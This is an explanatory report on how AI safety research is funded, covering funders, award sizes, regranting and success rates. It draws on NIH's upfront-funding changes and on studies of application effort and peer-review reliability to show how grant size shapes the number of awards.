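# Grant Size and Funding Concentration in AI Safety Research

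## Research grants and the funders of AI safety

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Outside AI companies, philanthropists fund most of this work through grants, and governments fund a smaller part. Funders have to decide how large each grant should be, and with a fixed budget, larger grants mean fewer of them. For example, $10 million pays for five grants of $2 million or 100 grants of $100,000.

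A funder with $10 million could make five awards of $2 million, each enough to keep a small team at work for a few years, or a hundred awards of $100,000. The smaller awards would reach twenty times as many people or groups, most of them for a year or less, but the funder's staff would have twenty times as many grants to check, pay and follow. Which is better depends partly on questions researchers can study, such as how much more research a team produces with a second million dollars and how many applicants are good enough to fund.

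### Terms

*Award size* is the total money in one grant, and *award length* is the number of years it covers. Size divided by length gives the annual cost. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund revises regularly. The annual cost of that grant is about $8.5 million. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Award size and annual cost are easy to confuse. A grant of $600,000 over three years is twice the size of a grant of $300,000 for one year, but its recipient has a third less to spend each year.

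A funder's *success rate* is the number of applications it funds divided by the number it reviews in the same round or year. The platform grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%, in a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. The rate rises to 7.5% if the 143 applications that the organisers screened out are not counted as reviewed. Much of the money in AI safety has no meaningful success rate, because Coefficient Giving and several other large funders find most of their grants through their own research.

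*Recipient concentration* is the degree to which a few researchers or organisations receive most of the money. The 88 awards in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) total $34.33 million. The eight awards above $1 million make up about a third of that total, and the smallest 44 make up about 15%.

*Funder concentration* is the degree to which most of a field's money comes from a few funders. It can be high even when recipient concentration is modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran its 2025 round for a single donor, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and made 88 awards with his money. Several funders can also support the same recipient. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient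 Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others.

*Field diversity* is the variety of topics, methods, people and institutions in a field, and a claim about it needs to specify which of these it concerns. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 research areas, from ways of provoking a language model into misbehaviour to mathematical theories of how models generalise. These areas cover a variety of topics, but if graduates of two training programmes did all the work in them, the field would still have little variety of people.

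### Kinds of award

Academic project grants pay a research group, usually at a university, for a defined piece of work with an end date. Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science program, announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), funds 27 projects at an average of about $370,000 each. The groups also receive computing support from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*.

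Governments mostly use project grants too. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million in its first round to more than 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Each project can receive up to £1 million, and the mean grant is about £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this money, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The institute has also given 20 projects seed grants of up to £200,000 each, which it describes in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

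General support is money that an organisation can spend on its own priorities. It takes more work for the funder at the start, because the funder has to judge everything the organisation does. For this reason, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, set a higher bar for general support than for projects. Coefficient Giving looked for organisations with a record of success whose future plans resembled their past work. For a first grant of any kind under that call, it typically preferred $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a possible renewal at a larger scale.

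SFF uses the term much more loosely. Nearly all of its 2025 awards are labelled "general support", from about $16,000 for the Millennium Project to about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, and a few of them pay for research led by one named person. Recipients may also get less than the stated amount, because about $9.7 million of the 2025 total was matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money from other donors.

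Stipends pay an individual for some months of study, independent research or a change of career. BlueDot Impact now makes more of these small awards than anyone else in the field. By 1 November 2026 it had made 95 career transition grants, with a mean of about $59,000, and 1,181 "rapid grants" for small projects, events and travel, with a mean of about $3,000. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made similar awards for longer. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to EA Funds, the group of donor-supported funds it belonged to. That gives a mean of roughly $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also backs individuals and new organisations, typically with less than $150,000.

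In regranting, a funder gives individuals or organisations, called regrantors, a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement. On Manifund, donors fund the programme, and Manifund assigns each regrantor a budget and handles the legal and payment work. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. SFF's Speculation Grants work similarly. Around 40 people each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants from it between SFF's main rounds.

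The case for regranting is that regrantors have local knowledge and let a funder find, assess and follow more proposals than its staff could alone. Manifund argues that a regrantor knows a few people and projects that no foundation has noticed, and that handing out another budget is easier than hiring and managing another employee. Both points are plausible, but Manifund made them while raising money for the programme and supports them with a list of early grants that turned out well. A fair test would compare full sets of grants by regrantors and by full-time staff, including the failures.

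Regranting also complicates what counts as an award, because several regrantors can fund the same project. Forethought, a research organisation, received $365,000 from five regrantors in amounts between $5,000 and $200,000. Since it began, the programme has made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The mean is about $15,000 per grant, or about $25,000 per project.

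### The main funders

The table below uses Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026. The mean is 2025 funding divided by the number of 2025 grants, where Manifund has both figures.

| Funder | What it is | Dollars in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Mean award in 2025 | Dollars expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $409M | 232 | $1.8M | $1B |
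| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | – | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | no figure | – | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | no figure | – | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | UK nonprofit with a pool of donors | no figure | no figure | – | $100M |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | 88 | $0.4M | $64M |
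| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | 0 | – | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | no figure | – | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $0.4M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation, a large-scale grantmaker since 2026 | $0 | 0 | – | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | no figure | – | about $10M |
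| Manifund | Platform for public proposals and regranting | $6M | 144 projects | $42,000 per project | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | Fund for early-stage work | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 | $4M |

Coefficient Giving's mean award is about forty times Manifund's, partly because funders divide the work by grant size, roughly at $200,000. Coefficient Giving's governance call sent projects that needed less than $200,000 a year to other funders first, and Longview rarely considers grants below that amount, according to Manifund (2025). The organisers of grantmaking.ai chose a range of $5,000 to $50,000 because big funders cannot handle grants that small, according to *We're building Grantmaking.ai*. Manifund and the LTFF, which mainly make grants below $200,000, together gave about $7 million in 2025.

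A few very large awards can raise the mean well above the typical grant. Coefficient Giving's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. In SFF's 2025 round of 88 awards, the mean was $390,000, but the median was about $240,000. The median is a better guide to what a typical recipient gets, though the mean is the right figure for calculating how many awards a budget will cover.

Coefficient Giving's public lists show 88 grants so far in 2026, with a mean of about $3.3 million. That is nearly double the 2025 mean, even though the lists omit its largest award. The increase was deliberate. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes giving bigger grants as one of the ways the organisation has changed its work. SFF's mean rose to about $550,000, while BlueDot Impact made over 1,200 grants, most of them for a few thousand dollars. An earlier edition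 of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the growth has mostly come from existing funders, with the OpenAI Foundation as the exception among the large ones.

All these figures should be read with some caution. Manifund describes many of them as best guesses from public information. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's public lists are incomplete. It reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but the public list for its whole AI fund adds up to only $324 million.

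The table also counts some money twice. A dollar that Coefficient Giving grants to BlueDot Impact, and that BlueDot then grants to a student, appears in both funders' rows, as do the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund. Manifund does not expect this to change the overall picture much. A larger problem is that the table omits what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It also omits government programmes such as the Alignment Project and gifts of computing time, including a commitment that the chip maker NVIDIA values at $250 million over five years.

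### Why most of the evidence comes from other fields

Measuring the effect of award size requires many awards of different sizes made under similar rules, and a record of what each recipient went on to produce. Public science funders can supply both. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, makes thousands of awards a year, scores the applications and publishes success rates, and researchers can link the awards to later papers. AI safety has no comparable data. By November 2026, Manifund had counted some 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders in its database, *Trace*, but these go back only to 2007, and the totals for funders that do not report are guesses. Most of the evidence on award size therefore comes from biomedicine and general science funders, which differ from AI safety funders in ways that affect how far the evidence applies to AI safety.

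AI safety is a young field, so many applicants have no long publication record for reviewers to judge. Most of the money is philanthropic, and a philanthropist can change course in a month without legislative approval. Many recipients work outside universities, which received only three of the 88 awards in SFF's 2025 round. An independent organisation that loses a grant may have to lay off staff, whereas a professor usually keeps their post. Costs also differ. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets for computing and for salaries high enough to attract top talent, and Schmidt Sciences is advertising fellowships for 2027 at $160,000, more than an entire $100,000 award. A dollar threshold from a study of biology laboratories therefore means little in AI safety until someone works out how many people it would employ, for how long, and with how much computing.

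## How award size and payment schedule set the number of grants

Larger awards reduce the number of grants, but how far and for how long depends on whether the extra money raises the annual cost or lengthens the award, and on whether the funder pays for each grant year by year or all at the start. NIH's recent history is a reasonable test of this, because NIH changed its payment schedule in 2025 while its budget stayed almost the same.

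### Paying year by year

Let B be the funder's yearly budget, c the annual cost of a grant and L its length in years. If the funder pays for one year at a time, the budget supports B/c active grants. Once the programme reaches a steady state, 1/L of those grants end each year and free money for new ones. The funder then makes B/(cL) new awards a year, which is the budget divided by the award size, cL. If the funder reviews A applications a year, the success rate is B/(cLA).

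A funder with a fixed budget of $40 million a year, a little more than SFF gave in 2025, can support 80 active grants that each pay $500,000 a year for four years. It can start 20 new grants each year. Doubling the award from $2 million to $4 million cuts this to 10. The number of active grants falls to 40 if the funder pays $1 million a year for four years, but stays at 80 if it pays $500,000 a year for eight years.

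Lengthening awards reduces the number of new grants only after a delay. If the funder moves to eight-year awards all at once, it can still start 20 grants a year for the first four years, because the old four-year grants keep ending on schedule. For the next four years no grants end, so it cannot start any. The average over the eight years is 10 a year, but the programme is closed to applicants in years five to eight. The funder can avoid this gap by lengthening only some of its awards at a time.

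Longer awards may also reduce the number of applications, since people who hold a grant have less reason to apply for another. Suppose the funder reviews 100 applications a year, 20 from holders whose grants are ending and 80 from everyone else, and funds 20 of them. With eight-year awards, only 10 holders a year need to reapply, so 90 applications compete for 10 awards and the success rate falls from 20% to 11%. The rate would have been 10% if applications had stayed at 100, so the drop in applications makes little difference here. It would make a much larger difference in a programme where most applicants already held grants.

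NIH's figures fit these formulas fairly well. According to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), the agency spent $25.7 billion on research project grants in fiscal 2024, at an average of about $620,000 each. NIH funded most of these grants one year at a time, so the average is close to an annual cost, and dividing total spending by it gives about 41,500 active grants. NIH made 10,265 new or renewal awards that year, about one for every four active grants, as expected if grants typically last four years.

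### Paying for all years upfront

Under upfront funding, which NIH calls multiyear funding, the funder charges the full cost of a grant to the budget of the year it makes the award. This does not change the number of grants in the long run. The $40 million funder would make 20 new awards of $2 million each year, and 80 would be active, as before. The transition is difficult because the funder still owes yearly payments on the grants it made under the old schedule.

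Suppose the funder starts charging the full amount of each new award to the budget for the year it makes the award. In the first year, 60 older grants continue and cost $30 million, which leaves $10 million for new grants. That would have covered first-year payments of $500,000 on 20 new grants, but it covers only five at the full $2 million each. As the older grants end, more of the budget becomes available for new ones.

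| Year | Owed on older grants | Left for new awards | New awards | Active grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $30M | $10M | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | $30M | $10M | 5 | 65 |
| 2 | $20M | $20M | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | $10M | $30M | 15 | 50 |
| 4 | $0 | $40M | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | $0 | $40M | 20 | 65 |
| 6 | $0 | $40M | 20 | 75 |
| 7 | $0 | $40M | 20 | 80 |

The number of new awards recovers in year four, and the number of active grants in year seven. Before then, the funder makes 30 fewer four-year grants than it otherwise would have, a loss of 120 grant-years of research, or $60 million. The funder still holds this money, because from then on it ends each year with $60 million set aside for later years of grants it has already awarded. (In general the sum is B(L − 1)/2.) The loss is temporary for the programme, but some of the researchers who would have held those 30 grants may have closed their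 groups by the time the numbers recover.

A partial switch to upfront payment reduces the number of new awards by less. If a share f of the money for new awards goes to upfront grants lasting L years, the number of new awards in the first year falls by a fraction f(1 − 1/L). With half the money upfront and four-year grants, the number falls by 37.5%, from 20 awards to 12 or 13.

NIH has to cover this loss from its yearly appropriation unless Congress adds money. A foundation with reserves could use them to pay the $60 million and keep starting 20 grants a year. A new funder has no older grants to pay for, so it can make 20 awards a year from the start if it funds them upfront. If it paid year by year and spent its full budget, it could start 80 grants in its first year and then none for three years. The new funder's case is probably more relevant to AI safety, where the OpenAI Foundation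 and Lightcone Commons both began making grants in 2026.

### The NIH budget doubling

Congress roughly doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. The success rate for research project grant applications rose somewhat during those years, then fell from above 30% to 20% or less within a couple of years after the doubling ended. It has stayed near that level since, even though the budget began to grow again in 2016. Jeremy Berg, who ran one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, sets out a model that accounts for most of this pattern in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (January 2026).

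The part of the model that predicts the number of new and renewal awards assumes that every grant lasts four years and that NIH pays for it yearly, so NIH starts each year with about three quarters of its grant money already committed. New awards come out of the rest, so their number is very sensitive to budget growth. If the $40 million funder's budget grew by $8 million a year for five years and then stopped at $80 million, it would start 36 grants a year for four years and 52 in the fifth. In the sixth year it would start only 36, although its budget would still be $80 million.

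The other part predicts applications from the inflation-adjusted budgets of the previous two years. Berg expected a negative coefficient on last year's budget and a positive one on the budget from the year before, because applications tend to rise fastest a year or two after budget growth slows. This may be because universities expand while budgets are growing, and the people they hire keep applying after the growth stops. Rejected applicants also reapply. After the doubling, the supply of new awards fell just as applications were rising fastest.

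Berg's predicted success rates have a correlation of 0.83 with the actual rates, and the averages are almost identical, at 23.7% and 23.6%. This is limited evidence for the model, because he fitted the application equation to figures from 1990 to 2024 and then tested the results against much the same years. The model also predicted large increases in applications from 2022 that had not occurred by the time his data ended. The commitment arithmetic doesn't need this fitting, and it reproduces the small yearly changes in awards well.

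It does worst between 2000 and 2006 because award sizes changed. Midway through the doubling, many NIH institutes started programmes for large research teams, whose awards were often several million dollars each. Part of the new money therefore went into larger grants, which Berg thinks kept success rates from rising to a level that might have been politically awkward.

Flat budgets then reduced the number of awards further. At NIH's National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), research costs outgrew the budget after 2003, and the institute made fewer awards in several categories as a result, according to its *Funding Trends & Support of Guiding Principles*. Berg estimates that a flat budget now loses about 2.7% of its purchasing power a year. At that rate, the $40 million funder could support only 70 of its 80 grants after five years.

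An AI safety funder that grows as quickly as Coefficient Giving could run into the same problem. If it pays multi-year grants in yearly installments while its budget is growing, it will make fewer new awards when the growth ends, even if its budget isn't cut.

### Upfront funding at NIH in 2025

From June 2025, NIH required half of its remaining money for competing research project grants to go to awards it paid for upfront rather than in yearly instalments. Competing grants are new grants and renewals that must win a fresh review. By Berg's count, upfront awards received 16.2% of the money for new and competing grants of all kinds in fiscal 2024 and 30.1% in fiscal 2025. The number of upfront R01s, NIH's standard research grant, rose from 21 to 743.

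*Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), counts awards instead of money and covers only competing research project grants. The share of those awards funded upfront rose from 10% to 25%.

The number of competing research project awards fell by 20.5%, from 10,265 to 8,161, while applications rose by 12.9% to 62,592. By NIH's figures, the success rate fell from 18.5% of applications to 13.0%. If applications had stayed at their 2024 level, the rate would have been 14.7%, so about two thirds of the fall came from fewer awards and the rest from more applications.

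Several other published success rates differ mainly in what they count. The rows for individual investigators in the table below come from a February post by NIH (2026). The row for all investigators totals the post's figures for separate career stages. An early-stage investigator is someone within ten years of finishing a degree or clinical training who has not yet won a substantial NIH grant. "R01-equivalent" covers R01s and similar awards.

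| Grants | Rate is a share of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research project grants | applications | 21.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| R01-equivalent grants | applications | 21.6% | 18.7% | 13.0% |
| New R01-equivalent grants, all investigators | people applying | 27.3% | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| New R01-equivalent grants, early-stage investigators | people applying | 29.8% | 26.1% | 18.9% |

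Rates per person are higher than rates per application because one person can submit several applications in a year. This may explain the 17% rate that United for Medical Research, an advocacy group, gives for 2025. *Data Show Dramatic Slowdown in NIH Grantmaking* (Agarwal, 2026) describes it as a share of applicants. A yearly rate also differs from the share that NIH funds in a single review round, because applicants can resubmit in a later round (ACT for NIH, *NIH FUNDING PROCESS*).

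Upfront funding probably accounts for more than half of the drop in awards. AAMC estimates that NIH's upfront funding for competing research project grants rose from $964 million to $2.1 billion. R01s made up $894 million of the 2025 total and almost none of the previous year's, so most of the increase paid for long grants. If those grants lasted four years, three quarters of the extra money, or about $850 million, went to later years. That money would have started nearly 1,400 more grants at $620,000 each, compared with an actual drop of 2,104. This estimate is rough because a new grant's first year can cost more or less than the average.

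The effect varied a lot between institutes. Mesa (2025), in *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*, found that new grants fell from 820 to 427 at the National Institute of Mental Health and from 1,013 to 816 at the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. Both institutes had nearly the same budget as in 2024. According to AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*, the National Cancer Institute estimated in July 2025 that it would fund 4% of R01 and R21 applications, down from 9%. (R21s are small exploratory grants of up to two years.) According to a note to the National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards*, the 2025 figures are not comparable with those from earlier years.

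### Delays, terminations and staff losses

NIH had other disruptions in these two years, including delays and grant terminations, and some accounts blame upfront funding for all of them. NIH spent its full grant budget in both years, so delays within a year could not by themselves reduce the number of awards. Terminations end grants that are already running, which reduces active research without lowering the success rate of new applications.

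Delay indirectly caused some of the loss that the calculation above assigns to upfront funding. Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment* (2026) reports that NIH was about 30% behind schedule in awarding money during 2025 and used upfront funding to catch up. An official with $2 million to commit in September can make one upfront award instead of four yearly ones. Late spending can also favour existing grants. Joanne Padrón Carney of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Mesa that renewals are quicker to process on a tight deadline.

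The following year, delays reduced the number of awards even though the upfront share hardly changed. By 6 March 2026 NIH had made 1,189 new and competing awards, compared with 2,322 at the same point in 2025 and 2,546 in 2024, according to Berg's counts in Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* (2026). Berg named three likely causes, none of them upfront funding: screening of proposals for agreement with new priorities, possible limits by the White House budget office on access to the money, and a lack of leaders at NIH's institutes. A 43-day government shutdown had also interrupted the start of the fiscal year.

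Most of that gap closed. By the end of March, NIH had made 54% fewer competing awards of all kinds than in the same period of fiscal 2024. By the end of September it had made 15,680, 2% fewer than in 2024, according to AAMC. In 2025 the full-year total fell by 19%.

The delays still hurt researchers. NPR's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026) found that the share of yearly renewals arriving at least 90 days late rose from 0.7% in the previous four years to 3.9% in fiscal 2025, and was 2.7% in fiscal 2026. Ryan Gutenkunst, who heads a biology department at the University of Arizona, told NPR that universities can often lend a laboratory money to cover a gap, but only for 90 days.

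According to Agarwal, NIH lost more than 4,000 employees, nearly a fifth of its staff, in about a year. A former official at one institute told NPR that it went from 11 grants-management specialists to three. Upfront funding saves some staff time because nobody has to issue yearly renewals, which may have made it more attractive to the depleted agency.

Terminations are a separate loss. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) counts 1,392 NIH awards that the government had terminated by 10 April 2026, with $539 million unspent. NIH later reinstated many terminated or paused grants.

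### The limit for 2026

Congress responded to the fall in success rates by limiting upfront funding in 2026. Section 240 of the appropriations act caps the money that NIH can commit to more than one year of a multiyear award at the 2025 amount. Agarwal describes the cap as a percentage of grants, but the text that AAMC reproduces limits the dollar amount. A Senate amendment would have returned upfront funding to its 2024 level, whereas the final version held it near the 2025 level.

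Before the fiscal 2026 awards were known, Berg used a model to predict that NIH would make 9,136 new and renewal grants that year under the old pattern of payment. The extra upfront awards of 2025 raise the prediction to 9,751, because NIH no longer owes yearly payments on them. If the upfront share stays at 30.1% instead of returning to 16.2%, the model predicts about 970 fewer awards than that. Berg assumes equal numbers of two-year and four-year upfront awards, and with that mix the formula for a partial switch also gives a loss of about 10%.

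The figure of 970 compares 2026 with a scenario in which NIH returned to its old practice that year. The remaining total, about 8,800, is only about 4% below what the model predicts if NIH had never expanded upfront funding, because the money NIH prepaid in 2025 had already begun to help.

AAMC's count for 2026 is consistent with such a recovery, which may have been stronger than Berg expected. The 15,680 awards include training, career and other grants as well as research projects, so the count doesn't test this directly. If research project grants changed at the same rate as the total, NIH made about 10,000 of them. NIH spent an estimated $1.9 billion funding competing research project grants upfront, slightly less than in 2025. Of the grants funded this way, 56% were R21s, up from nearly half, and these two-year grants tie up less future money than four-year ones.

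The total number of NIH awards makes the situation look worse than it is. By AAMC's figures, the total fell from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. It includes a grant paid yearly in every year but a grant paid upfront only once, so some of the missing awards are active projects that no longer need a yearly payment.

Success rates will probably recover more slowly than awards. If NIH made 2% fewer research project awards in 2026 than in 2024, and applications stayed at their 2025 level, the rate would be about 16%, above 13.0% but below the 18.5% of 2024.

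NIH (2026) announced in October 2026 that 1,648 early-stage investigators had received R01-equivalent grants in fiscal 2026, the most on record and 25% above the ten-year average of 1,323. The total was up from 1,144 in 2025 but only 39 higher than in 2022. NIH published this count without the number of applicants. If as many early-stage investigators applied as in 2025, about 27% succeeded, compared with 29.8% in 2023. NIH gives these applicants priority, so their gains do not show that other groups recovered equally well. NIH's proposed cap on simultaneous grants per investigator (*What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026) would also affect who holds grants more than how many the budget can fund.

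### The case for upfront funding

NIH argues that upfront funding gives a funder more flexibility, because yearly payment commits much of each future budget before the year begins. Upfront funding does leave more money for new projects once the old commitments run out. The $40 million funder has $10 million free each year under yearly payment and the full $40 million after its transition to upfront funding, but it makes 20 new grants a year in both cases.

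Upfront funding lets the funder change direction or absorb a budget cut without stopping new awards. Under yearly payment, a 25% cut to the $40 million budget would remove all the money for new grants if the funder kept its existing promises. With upfront funding, the same cut would eliminate five of the 20 new awards and would not affect existing grants. This seems a real advantage for a funder with uncertain income.

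Berg sees little benefit for researchers in upfront funding, because NIH has historically approved 98 to 99% of yearly renewals and grant holders were already fairly safe. He also thinks it weakens NIH's oversight. The late renewals of 2025 and 2026 make his point about safety less convincing, since an upfront grant has no renewal to wait for. But upfront funding doesn't fully protect researchers, because the money stays in the Treasury until they spend it and the government can still terminate the grant. On oversight, AAMC notes that holders of upfront grants must still file yearly progress reports.

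Berg also suspects a political purpose. The administration proposed the change alongside a cut of about 40% to NIH's budget, and he argues that an agency with few existing commitments would be easier to cut or to break up into grants to the states. His evidence for the motive is circumstantial, but the arithmetic supports the narrower claim that commitments make a budget harder to cut quickly, which NIH describes as inflexibility.

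Berg estimates that a 4% increase in NIH's appropriation, or 6.7% after allowing for inflation, would have paid for the higher upfront share in 2026 without reducing the number of new grants. A small increase has a large effect because none of it is already committed.

For fiscal 2027, the administration has proposed that NIH pay for all competing research project grants upfront, according to AAMC. It has also proposed cutting NIH's $47.5 billion budget by $5 billion, according to BioSpace's *Almost every new drug approved from 2010-24 had NIH backing* (2026). Congress has approved neither change. It has frozen spending at the previous year's level until 11 December 2026, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). On Berg's assumptions about award length, raising the share funded upfront from 30% to 100% in a single year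 would cut new awards by more than half, even with a flat budget.

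## What low success rates cost applicants and reviewers

When a funder makes fewer awards and just as many people apply, applicants spend more working time per award. The outcome also depends more on luck, because reviewers must pick a few winners from many applications of similar quality. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from public funders of health research.

### Time spent on applications

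*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed applicants to the main grant scheme of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). The council received 3,727 proposals in March 2012 and funded 731 of them. Researchers spent an average of 38 working days on a new proposal and 28 on a resubmission, or 34 days overall. The whole round took about 550 working years, worth AU$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the scheme's budget. Applicants therefore spent about 173 working days per award, including the time of those who failed.

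The estimate is based on 285 researchers who reported their hours from memory, though they did so soon after the deadline and before they knew the results. It leaves out the time spent by administrative staff and reviewers, and the time spent on abandoned proposals. Panels of 10 to 12 experts met for a week, and each member ranked 50 to 100 proposals. At that rate, the meetings alone would have taken roughly 8 to 19 working years. Reading the proposals would add to this, but applicants probably still did most of the work.

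Surveys elsewhere give somewhat lower figures. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) reports that American astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 171 hours on a proposal, a little over four working weeks. In both surveys, people who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. But the American academics who wrote more proposals won more money, which gives each researcher a reason to keep applying even though extra applications lower everyone else's chances.

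Suppose 100 researchers each spend 30 days on a proposal, or 3,000 days in all. That is 300 days per award if the funder makes 10 awards, and 100 days if it makes 30. But a funder with a fixed budget can make 30 awards only by cutting each to a third of the size, so applicants still spend the same amount of time per dollar awarded. Smaller awards reduce that time only if applicants spend less time on each proposal.

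### The contest model

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, used the economic theory of contests to model how much effort applicants put into proposals. In their model, each researcher has an idea whose scientific value the funder cannot see. Stronger proposals take more time away from research, but good ideas are easier to write up well than poor ones, which allows a competition to sort them. Researchers choose the proposal strength that gives them the best return, weighing the prize and their chance of winning it against the research they give up. Writing a proposal also sharpens ideas, so the model counts only part of the effort as waste.

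In the simplest case, reviewers rank proposals perfectly. If the funder can support 15% of researchers, the cut-off is the value, *v\**, of an idea that is better than 85% of the others. Every winner has to write a proposal so strong that a researcher just below the cut-off would gain nothing by matching it. A researcher right at the cut-off therefore wastes research time worth *v\**, the full value of the project. Researchers with better ideas waste less research time on an equally strong proposal. With the cost function that Gross and Bergstrom use for illustration, a winner whose project is worth *v* wastes research time worth *v\**²/*v*.

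The table applies this formula to their illustrative spread of ideas, in which weak ideas are common and the best possible idea has a value of 1.

| Share of researchers funded | Value of the idea at the cut-off | Average value per award | Average waste per award | Net gain per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

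As the success rate falls, the funded projects get better, but the waste grows faster. At a 1% success rate, the effort spent on applications could have produced almost as much science as the grants do. The waste is greater if a grant also brings private rewards such as promotion, because researchers will work harder on their applications and the extra work adds nothing to science. If those rewards are worth 0.25, the waste at a 15% success rate rises to 0.85 per award, which is more than the research is worth.

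Gross and Bergstrom did not take these numbers from data, so only the direction of the result should carry over to real funders. The assumption of perfect review overstates the problem, because applicants gain less from polishing when reviewers cannot tell very good proposals from excellent ones. In that case, even a competition with a single winner can leave science better off. The model also leaves out the value of reusing a rejected proposal elsewhere.

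The evidence that applicants behave this way is thin but suggestive. The NHMRC cut its application form roughly in half for 2014, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals, individually and in total. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) puts the total at 614 working years, up from 574 in 2012, though it also gives the increase as 67 years, which does not match those figures. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation tried a short first-stage application, with full proposals only from those who passed. According to Gross and Bergstrom, this hardly reduced the total workload, and the divisions later dropped it. Both cases fit the model's prediction that effort depends more on the prize and the number of winners than on the format of the application.

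Gross and Bergstrom say that their model does not settle whether a few large grants or many small ones are better. The answer depends on how much science a smaller grant can produce. Suppose a funder that supports 15% of researchers splits each award into three, and a third of the money produces a third of the science. The funder can then support 45% of researchers, and applicants put in less effort because each award is worth a third as much. For the same total spending, the net gain rises from 0.18 to 0.28. The advantage of smaller grants would be larger if the first dollars of a grant were the most productive, and could disappear if projects need a minimum amount to work at all.

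### How far reviewers agree

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues ran a mock review in which 43 experienced NIH reviewers assessed 25 real applications. NIH had funded some of these at the first attempt and the rest only after revision. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), their university's account of the study, reports that reviewers' scores differed as much as if they had read different proposals. Each reviewer gave worse scores to proposals in which they had found more weaknesses, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

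Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still disagreed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports results from four mock panels that the same group set up. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before the meetings. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

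Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn against reading too much into the 2018 result. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If all the applications are good, those differences are small, and reliability can be close to zero even when reviewers could easily spot a bad one. This is a fair objection to using the study to judge peer review in general, but it matters less to a funder with a success rate of 5% or 10%, which has to choose among good applications.

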